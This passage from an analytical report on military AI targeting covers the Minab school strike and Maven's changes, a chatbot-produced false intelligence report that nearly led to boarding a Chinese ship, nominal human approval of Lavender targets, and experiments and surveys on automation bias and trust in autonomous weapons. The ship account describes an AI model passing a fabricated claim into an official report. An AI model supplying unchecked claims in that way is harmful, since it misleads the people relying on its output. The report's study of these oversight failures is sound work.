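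Others blame the speed of targeting. Defense One argues the strike shows that Maven lets the military produce targets faster than people can validate them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, so "mistakes will be made". Larry Lewis, who also studied the Patriot shootdowns, said civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error.

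CNN's report on the bypassed warnings, published in July, four months after Albergotti's article, is the best evidence for the tempo account because it connects a skipped check to the rush for targets. But speed cannot explain why the record stayed wrong for at least ten years, most of them without any rush. Both accounts are partly right, because people and poorly connected databases produced the error in peacetime, and haste at the start of the war removed a chance to catch it.

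It is harder to say whether Maven caused the haste. Commanders might have wanted a thousand targets on the first day with any software, but with slower tools their staff might not have been able to prepare so many. The staff could also have checked more of the targets. If an analyst needs an hour to compare a target with recent images and public sources, 63 analysts could check 1,000 targets in two eight-hour days. Albergotti reports that human reviewers looked over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, but had little reason to doubt this one without comparing old and new photographs. Air Force Times reports that Central Command had cut its civilian casualty team from ten people to one.

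### Missing findings and changes to Maven

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Central Command received the investigators' report in April, but the Pentagon had not released any findings by late November. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

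Cohen reports that the Pentagon also did not order the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the available intelligence. An official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the investigation's report needed more work because the failures went back years. Other sources said Central Command had restricted access to the investigators' interviews, which could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. Lewis thinks the greatest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

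The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes. The Maven software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself. The number of people using Maven rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, according to Harper.

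These changes address the part of the failure that software can fix. A search of public sources might well have found the school, and stricter refreshing would have helped if someone had compared recent images with old ones. But if CNN's sources are right, the databases had already displayed warnings to commanders that their intelligence was out of date. A new warning would be no better if commanders could bypass it just as easily. A specific warning such as "a business directory lists a school here" would help more, because it would apply to very few targets, while "this record is old" may apply to hundreds. Better still, Maven could hold back a flagged target until a named person had recorded a reason for clearing it.

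Nobody outside the military can yet say whether Maven increases or reduces civilian deaths overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after its introduction. The AI did not necessarily cause the increase, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, an American intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces nearly boarded the ship because of the report, according to CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) in their September article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

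*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the error spread, citing CNN's four anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. It looked like any other report, so readers had no obvious reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied its central claim.

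Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and called off the operation. One source said the report had "almost started a war", though a boarding can end peacefully. Boarding a Chinese ship would still have been a serious step.

The accounts omit why officials looked again at the intelligence. A routine review before boarding may have caught the error, or someone may have found the claim odd, known the ship, or happened to ask where the information came from. The military can expect a required check to catch other errors, but if one person just happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through. The accounts also omit who stopped the operation, how close the boarding party was and what the ship was actually carrying. Central Command did not immediately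 comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Checking the report against the original intelligence exposed the error, just as NORAD's officers in 1979 and 1980 recognized false alarms by comparing the display with the sensor data. The check was possible because the original intelligence still existed and somebody could consult it. Rereading the finished report would not have exposed the error. According to CNN, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information that AI has produced.

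### When approval is only nominal

Approval is nominal when a person formally authorises an action but could not notice if it were wrong, or could not stop it after noticing. The three cases fit this description to different degrees.

| | Lavender | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About 20 seconds for each person, by one officer's account | Years to correct the record, then a final review in the last day or two | Unknown, but enough to look again after aircraft had taken off |
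| Independent information | Raw intelligence that officers did not have to examine | The 2019 note, recent satellite images and public listings, none of which changed the decision | The underlying intelligence, which officials consulted |
| Authority to stop | The approving officer could refuse | Commanders could remove the target, but the analyst's note stopped nothing | Officials were able to call off the operation |
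| Workload | Up to 37,000 marked people | More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | One ship |

In all three cases somebody had the authority to stop the action, so authority alone did not protect anyone. The error came to light only in the case where officials had a single decision to make and went back to the original intelligence. This fits the theory that a check does little good without independent information and time to use it. But three cases can't prove the theory, especially when we don't know why officials took a second look at the ship. The ship may also have received more attention because it was Chinese and the claim was about nuclear weapons.

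The effect of nominal approval is easiest to estimate for Lavender. If 10% of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly and officers approved everyone, all 3,700 mistakes would have stayed on the list. If officers had performed like the independent operator in the earlier radar example, who passes 95% of correct targets and rejects 90% of false ones, only 370 mistakes would have stayed, but officers would also have removed about 1,700 real suspects.

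An army can measure whether its reviewers actually check the targets they approve. A reviewer who rejects nobody from a list with a 10% error rate is not checking it. Rejections alone prove little, because a reviewer might reject the wrong people. The army could learn more by inserting targets it knows are false, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from attacking them, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures. None of the published accounts mentions such a test for Lavender or Maven. Laboratory research on automation bias is one reason to expect that reviewers would miss some of the false targets even without a heavy workload.

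### The moral crumple zone

A nominal approval can still determine who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who has limited control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails. In Elish's comparison, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest human operator absorbs the blame to protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation that built it. Her examples include Three Mile Island, where the operators received much of the blame although information they needed was hidden from them in the control room.

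The officer with twenty seconds for each name fits Elish's description well. If an air strike killed the wrong man, the log would record that this officer had approved it, but not who had set the threshold, accepted a 10% error rate or decided how many officers would check the list. Those people had more influence over the number of wrongful deaths than the officer did. The Patriot's tactical director in 2003, for whom an Army board recommended a reprimand, was in a similar position.

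The idea of a crumple zone fits Minab less well. An intelligence analyst who failed to update one record among thousands, in a database that depended on manual entry, could become a crumple zone. But if CNN's account is correct, senior commanders knowingly bypassed warnings. They had real control over the decision, so blaming them would be fair and would not make them crumple zones. Calling both failures "human error" hides this difference in control, which matters most for deciding who is responsible.

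Blame can also shift from people to software. In the first days after the strike, many critics suspected Claude, which drew attention away from the people who maintained the target list and those who approved it. Blaming software is convenient because no court can try it and no commander has to resign on its behalf. In the case of the ship, blaming only the chatbot would be as misleading as blaming only the analyst. The analyst passed on a claim without verifying it, but the organisation had supplied the chatbot and let its output circulate in the same format as verified intelligence.

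To judge responsibility fairly, investigators would need a record of what each person saw, how long they had, which warnings they received and whether they could have stopped the attack. Maven could log most of this automatically. The record would have to cover the people who set thresholds and staffing levels as well as those who gave the final approval. Someone outside the command that carried out the strike would also have to see it. In July, the members of Congress who had asked for the findings of the Minab investigation were still waiting for them.

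## Controlled experiments: how well people supervise automated systems

In an experiment, researchers choose when the machine will be wrong and count how often people notice. Accident investigators can't measure how often people notice, because they seldom learn about the errors that crews caught. But experiments are less realistic. Most participants in the studies below were students or civilians at a screen, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

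### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a comparison of people working with and without an automated aid. In their experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Each student followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map were always right.

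Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong prompts for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed only 3% of the same ones. Students with the aid also followed the wrong prompts 65% of the time, even though an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted them, and only one student avoided all six of these errors. Psychologists call missing an unannounced event an omission error and following a wrong prompt a commission error.

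Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid alone was correct on about 88, so adding a person gained almost nothing. The students also underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They relied on it despite being sceptical of it, which is why Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance matters.

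Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a display gave a false warning of an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough evidence. In a separate study, 75% of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper one. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* reports that NASA crews with electronic checklists also talked less before acting, which weakened the check that a second pilot normally provides.

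Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" expected evidence that had not been there. An investigator who asks a crew why it fired may therefore get an honest but false account of what was on the screen.

### Losing track while the machine works

People who watch a machine work can lose track of the situation it is handling. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's advice), then made the system fail. Participants with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness participants lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought participants most likely lost awareness because they had started passively receiving answers instead of working them out.

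The supervisor of an autonomous weapon is in this passive position by design. In the earlier example of a missile flying at 900 m/s, the crew had about eight seconds to check the contact and decide. A supervisor who first has to work out what is happening could use up all that time.

In this research, complacency means checking a machine too little while it is running. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that it occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

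This is a serious problem for weapons that rely on machine learning. A brittle classifier can be accurate for months in familiar terrain, so that its supervisors learn to stop checking it, and then fail sharply when the unit moves to a town.

### Visible errors and the cry-wolf effect

People can also trust a machine too little. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students at Cameron University to look at photographs of Fort Sill, an American army base, and say whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, the students trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

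A mistake that looks stupid to a person may be especially damaging to trust. An operator who has seen the software label a tractor as a tank may ignore it the next day when it correctly reports a tank the operator cannot see, which is an example of disuse.

The "cry wolf" effect is a common form of disuse, in which people who have heard many false alarms begin to ignore alarms, including true ones. In the earlier radar example, where one contact in 1,000 was hostile, only 9% of the detector's flags were correct. Suppose the crew responds by investigating only one flag in ten. The detector still flags 99 of every 100 hostile contacts, but the crew will look at only about ten of them.

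Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the machine raises an alarm, from reliance, which in this narrower sense is relaxing when it doesn't. Dixon and Wickens found in 2006 that false alarms mainly reduced compliance, while misses mainly reduced reliance. A year later, Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both. In that experiment, an aid prone to false alarms also harmed performance on the automated task more than an aid prone to misses did, and harmed performance on a simultaneous second task at least as much.

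Lowering a detector's threshold to avoid misses may therefore lead the crew to miss more. The best threshold for the machine alone may not be best for the machine and its operator together, so testers need to measure performance in both cases.

### When an aid stops helping

An aid can be so unreliable that people do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled the results of many experiments and put the threshold at a reliability of about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* gives a similar figure, about 75%, and explains that poor aids do harm because people rely on an aid less as it gets worse, but not by enough. Someone who weighed the aid's advice correctly would never do worse with it than without it.

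The threshold is an average over very different tasks. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, argued that it needed more study before being applied to identifying vehicles on a battlefield. Maven's accuracy was reported as about 60% in 2024, which is below the threshold, but the two figures may not be comparable. An accuracy of 60% is much harder to reach when there are many possible labels than in a yes-or-no task, where guessing is right about half the time if both answers are equally common.

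*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that when an aid is more reliable than the person using it, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than if the person always accepted the aid's answer. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that had a sensitivity (*d*′) of 3 and displayed how certain it was. They used its information poorly, and much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's.

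Combining the person's and the aid's judgments badly can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is equally often yes and no, and neither the person nor the aid favours one answer. An aid with a *d*′ of 3 is right about 93% of the time, and a person with a *d*′ of 1.5 about 77%. If their errors were independent and they combined their evidence perfectly, they would be right about 95% of the time. If the person tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, they would be right only 85% of the time, so adding a human check would make the army less accurate than using the aid alone.

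That calculation assumes the aid works as well in the field as in the test. If the aid's accuracy fell to 60% in fog while a person was still right 77% of the time, the person would be the better judge, and always accepting the machine's answer would be a bad rule.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow a machine in a simulated drone war. The researchers first showed participants images of children and of destruction from a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried.

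Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told them that the final decision was theirs. The robot disagreed in half of the 12 rounds regardless of who was right, but participants did not know this. The first experiment used students in a laboratory, and the second used American adults online.

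| Measure | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answers. Accuracy over all rounds therefore fell only about half as much as in the rounds with disagreement, by roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online adults. This was still a large loss, given that the robot's advice contained no information.

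The robot's appearance made little difference. A humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and online participants changed their answers 65% of the time even for a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. They rated the machines as much better at the task than themselves. People who changed their answers had initially been less confident than people who did not. Participants were also less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests some reluctance to kill.

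Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often. This would have been difficult to work out from 12 rounds. If a student was right 72% of the time and an excellent robot 90% of the time, with independent errors, they would still disagree in about four of the 12 rounds. The students saw six disagreements, and nobody told them who had been right.

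It was therefore reasonable to give some weight to the robot, which claimed to process images of this kind. The experiment shows that people who cannot check their own answer will readily accept one from an untested machine, but a drone operator with live video could look again and so might not do the same. The researchers stress that the task did not resemble real target identification.

### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

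Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. They then usually received a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation at random to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and described it as extensively tested or still being tested.

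Participants changed their answers after AI advice about 23% of the time. Those who knew a little about AI changed most often. The researchers estimated the chance of changing at 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

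The study is better evidence about who defers to a machine than about who defers wrongly, because these percentages include changes that followed correct advice. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, and someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart may be sensible to accept advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This time they also measured how often people followed wrong AI advice, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex and other differences.

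The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference to the civilians. The cadets' response is a promising sign of calibrated trust, although the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice.

Training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, so the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgment, and the statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for this advantage. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

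Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They cite the example of the Vincennes crew, who misjudged the airliner, which Aegis had assessed correctly. In their experiment, cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, much more often than they followed wrong advice.

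That figure is probably far too high. The paper describes it as covering only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials with advice, almost the same as the 516 the paper counts. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. In those trials, a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. This does not undermine the finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians.

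### Soldiers who preferred human advice

The largest experiment with military personnel also found little sign of blind trust. *Black Box Warfare* (abstract in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. Participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the system's recommendations reduced this aversion.

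Yahli Shereshevsky, apparently one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but cautions that this was a single study with clear limitations.

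Soldiers can prefer human advice to an algorithm's without checking either carefully. Suppose they approve 95% of the targets a human officer proposes and 90% of those software proposes. They are averse to the algorithm, but they may be approving both kinds of target with little scrutiny, and only a test with known false targets would show whether they are. The soldiers in the experiment also knew that researchers were studying them, and did not have thousands of names to get through. The results therefore do not refute the officers who described approving Lavender's targets in twenty seconds, although Kahn and colleagues, citing The Washington Post, think that account was probably incorrect.

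Other studies found similar caution. In an experiment by Pearson (2016), 126 people chose a route for a military convoy after getting conflicting advice from a person and an automated tool. They trusted the tool less as their workload rose, and trusted the human adviser more as the danger rose. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants doubted whether a robot could understand morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. But what people report doesn't always match what they do. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning also believed they would want more evidence.

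These results may differ because of whether people could check the machine and whether they had attention to spare. Holbrook's participants could not check the machine, and most deferred to it. West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide and had no other task, and they usually resisted wrong advice. Skitka's students could have checked the gauges, but they were also steering with a joystick, and they followed most of the wrong prompts. No experiment has varied both conditions with the same people, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

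### Orders, prompts and a second person

Obvious remedies had little effect in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 144 students used the same flight simulator, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. The researchers told some that they could check the aid's prompts, ordered others to check every prompt, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with each prompt.

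The second person, the order to check and the word on the screen did not significantly reduce either kind of error. The lesson about errors did reduce commission errors, in which students trusted wrong information on the screen. Those who received it made 2.6 out of a possible six, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary instructions. It did not reduce omission errors, in which students missed problems the screen didn't show.

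With 96 crews in 12 combinations of conditions, the experiment could have missed small benefits. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which may have distracted them. But real crews are busy too, and the result is a reason to test whether a second approver helps before counting one as a safeguard.

Mosier and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference either. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful people. An army cannot assume that having commanders sign a form will make them check a weapon more carefully.

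Training on machine failures looks more promising, given the results from Skitka's students and perhaps from West Point. But Alberdi (2009) warns that training and new procedures don't address every cause of apparent over-reliance. For example, training can't give an overloaded operator more time.

### Confidence displays and explanations

A machine that displays its uncertainty could show people when to check it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which such displays helped people notice unreliable advice, made them think more carefully and reduced over-reliance. But in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people underused an accurate aid even though it displayed its certainty. These displays also help only if the machine is uncertain when it is wrong. A brittle classifier can give a wrong label with 99.9% confidence,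 and displaying that number would discourage the operator from checking.

Telling people that a machine is an expert can also lead them to accept more of its mistakes. According to Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009), 41 people in a target-detection experiment followed an aid more often when the researchers presented it as an expert than as a novice, and they confirmed more of the "expert" aid's false targets.

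Explanations can make both good and bad advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, who answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, a supporting citation raised the physician's chance of accepting the advice from 34% to 77%. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, a citation lowered the chance of resisting it from 92% to 35%.

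Whether such citations help on balance depends on how often the model is right. If a physician is right 71% of the time and the model's errors are independent of the physician's, they help only when the model is right more than about 76% of the time. The same would apply to a targeting system that gave its reasons. The classifier in the earlier example was right 98% of the time in the desert and 70% in a town, so persuasive explanations would help in the desert and do harm in the town. This calculation is rough, because advice with citations may differ from advice without them in other ways.

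*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions two in which adding explanations or integrating the system better into people's work did not change how much they relied on it. The Israeli experiment found that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, but their main measured effect was to make soldiers as willing to approve the software's targets as a human officer's, which is an improvement only if the targets are correct. An explanation that directs the operator to evidence from another source, such as a recent photograph of the building, would be more useful than one that only gives reasons for the software's conclusion.

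### Deciding first and having more time

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice, so that they think for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which this kind of forced thinking reduced over-reliance among people planning healthy meals. Yet Holbrook's own participants always answered first, and most still changed their minds when the robot disagreed. Answering first does not help much if people have little confidence in their answer and no way to check it.

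Asking operators to log a judgement before the software displays its own still produces a useful record, because their army can count how often they change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Without the first answer, an approval could mean that the operator agreed with the software or never looked.

Few experiments seem to test the effect of extra time directly. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of time. In Holbrook's experiment, people could think for as long as they liked after the picture reappeared, but they could not inspect the symbol that was missing from it. Extra time helps little unless the operator can use it to get more information.

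Giving operators fewer decisions may help them more than giving them more time. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), people classified objects on a simulated radar display by following a decision tree. At higher workloads they could skip steps, make mistakes or run out of time. The researchers measured how operators' hit and false alarm rates varied with workload, then used those rates to decide which objects the software should pass to a person. For a weapon crew, this would mean reserving human checks for the objects where they matter most. The software would have to recognise those objects, and it might fail to refer the ones it had confidently misclassified.

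### From the laboratory to crews under fire

Professionals generally resist bad advice better than novices, but the difference is too small to dismiss the student experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

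Those radiologists had the image in front of them and years of training in reading such images. Weapon operators also learn to trust a system through demonstrations and exercises in which it works well, so they could respond the same way when they first seriously encounter its errors. But radiologists make hard judgements from a single image, while a crew that can turn a camera towards a vehicle or call another unit has better ways to catch a mistake, as did the child-welfare screeners studied by De-Arteaga and colleagues.

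The laboratory error rates are also much higher than a fielded weapon's should be, because researchers need many machine errors to measure people's responses in an hour. The robot in the drone experiment gave random advice, and the radiologists' system was wrong in 30% of the later cases. Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate machines suggests that supervisors would be less alert to each failure of a more reliable weapon. The experiments may therefore underestimate the share of errors that real crews miss, although those crews would have fewer errors to catch.

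Real danger could make people supervise machines better or worse. A soldier who knows that a mistake will kill someone may check more carefully than a student working for course credit, and participants in the Israeli and convoy experiments were more cautious towards machines as the imagined stakes rose. But the sailors on the Vincennes faced real danger, and several of them misread the altitude on their own instruments. No ethical experiment can reproduce the fear of an incoming missile, so researchers can only approximate it with realistic exercises.

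Controlled experiments can reproduce tiredness. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* studied people looking for undersea threats with software that marked possible targets. The software did not improve detection while people were alert. With it, their detection did not get worse as they tired, which is a benefit for crews on long watches. But fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms, so a tired operator may be less likely to ask for a second opinion on a target that isn't there.

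## Surveys: whether soldiers and the public trust autonomous weapons

The experiments on automation bias measured how people respond to a machine's advice, while surveys record what people think of weapons that most of them have never seen. Survey answers can show which uses people accept, how much they expect to rely on a weapon and how much human oversight they want, but not whether the weapon deserves that trust, because respondents can't measure how well it performs.

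### Public opinion in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The polling company Ipsos ran it between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each set the uses gave the AI increasing control over the decision. The table shows the average of the nine national scores.

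| | AI analyses information | AI makes suggestions during combat | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | 5.27 (finding supply routes in satellite images) | 5.15 (recommending evacuation routes) | 5.10 (controlling drones that disrupt communications) |
| Lethal | 5.05 (identifying targets for future air strikes) | 4.92 (suggesting attack options) | 4.51 (detecting and destroying enemy units) |

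Opposition is strongest when a system is both lethal and operates without a human. Compared with analysing satellite images, identifying targets for air strikes scored 0.22 points lower, and letting AI control the communications drones scored 0.17 lower. If these two effects only added up, the autonomous weapon would have scored about 4.88. It scored 4.51, so roughly half of its total drop comes from combining lethality with the absence of a human.

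The wording may explain part of this. The question about the weapon stressed that it worked "without human intervention", while the question about disrupting communications said only that an AI system controlled the drones, so some respondents may have imagined an operator supervising the drones. Each box in the table also contains only one example, so the researchers could not separate the effect of autonomy from other differences between the tasks.

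The autonomous weapon came last in every country, with average ratings of 3.89 in the United Kingdom, 4.15 in Germany, 4.31 in the United States, 4.98 in China and 5.06 in Taiwan. Only the British average was below 4, the middle of the scale, and its margin of error just reaches 4. Only about 5% of the variation in overall support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. American ratings of the autonomous weapon were spread almost as widely as if equal numbers of people had chosen each point on the scale.

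The best predictor of support was a person's general opinion of AI. People who were one standard deviation more convinced of AI's benefits to society rated the autonomous weapon about 0.74 points higher, while those one standard deviation more morally opposed to lethal autonomy rated it only 0.17 points lower. People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country would need the weapon against rivals who had it. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that everyday experience of AI may shape these views more than fear of killer robots does. If so, a good chatbot could increase public support for an autonomous weapon even though it provides no evidence about that weapon.

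### Two questions, two answers

The same respondents also rated their agreement that machines should never make decisions about life and death "without human control". Agreement averaged 6.0 out of 7 and was lowest in China, at 5.49. Taken literally, that principle rules out the autonomous weapon that the same people, on average, found moderately appropriate. In Taiwan, agreement with the principle averaged 5.71, and the weapon's average rating for appropriateness was 5.06.

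A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure, and an arms company the second. People easily agree with a general principle before they think of a case where following it might have bad consequences. The survey also made the weapon sound defensive by calling it a "defense system" that destroyed "enemy units", which may have made people think of missiles and tanks rather than soldiers. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral opposition would have mattered more if they had described an offensive weapon.

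In France, 28.5% of respondents chose "cannot assess" for all six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six unrated. The averages above include only people who gave a rating, so they may overstate support somewhat.

### American officers and cadets

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the American military draws its future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology used in a large war against an equal opponent. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. The officers rated their trust in each technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range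 from 0 to 1.

The officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 for technology whose control could pass between a person and the machine. Since 0.5 is neutral, they leaned slightly towards trust even with full autonomy. However, many of the descriptions involved harmless jobs such as relaying messages. Combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust by 0.12, and the public reacted similarly to that combination.

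Civilian deaths affected officers' trust much more than autonomy did. Raising the number of deaths from at most two to the highest level in the survey lowered trust by 0.31, while full autonomy lowered it by 0.09. But the officers knew from the descriptions how many civilians would die, and a real commander has to decide without knowing that. Autonomy might matter more to officers who had to estimate the deaths themselves.

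One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" before trusting a strike system with no human to hold accountable. That standard may not be safe if it means the share of all contacts classified correctly. The radar detector in the earlier example classified 99% of contacts correctly, but only 9% of its flags were right because threats were so rare. The standard is far stricter if 95% means the share of chosen targets that are valid. Officers who read "precision" differently could have given the same rating to very different imagined weapons.

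Earlier studies of the American public, which Lushenko reviews, also found that support for autonomous weapons depends on the details. In one, misidentified targets reduced approval more than any other factor. In another, support rose when the weapons would protect soldiers. A 2025 study found that senior British officers weighed much the same factors as the Americans.

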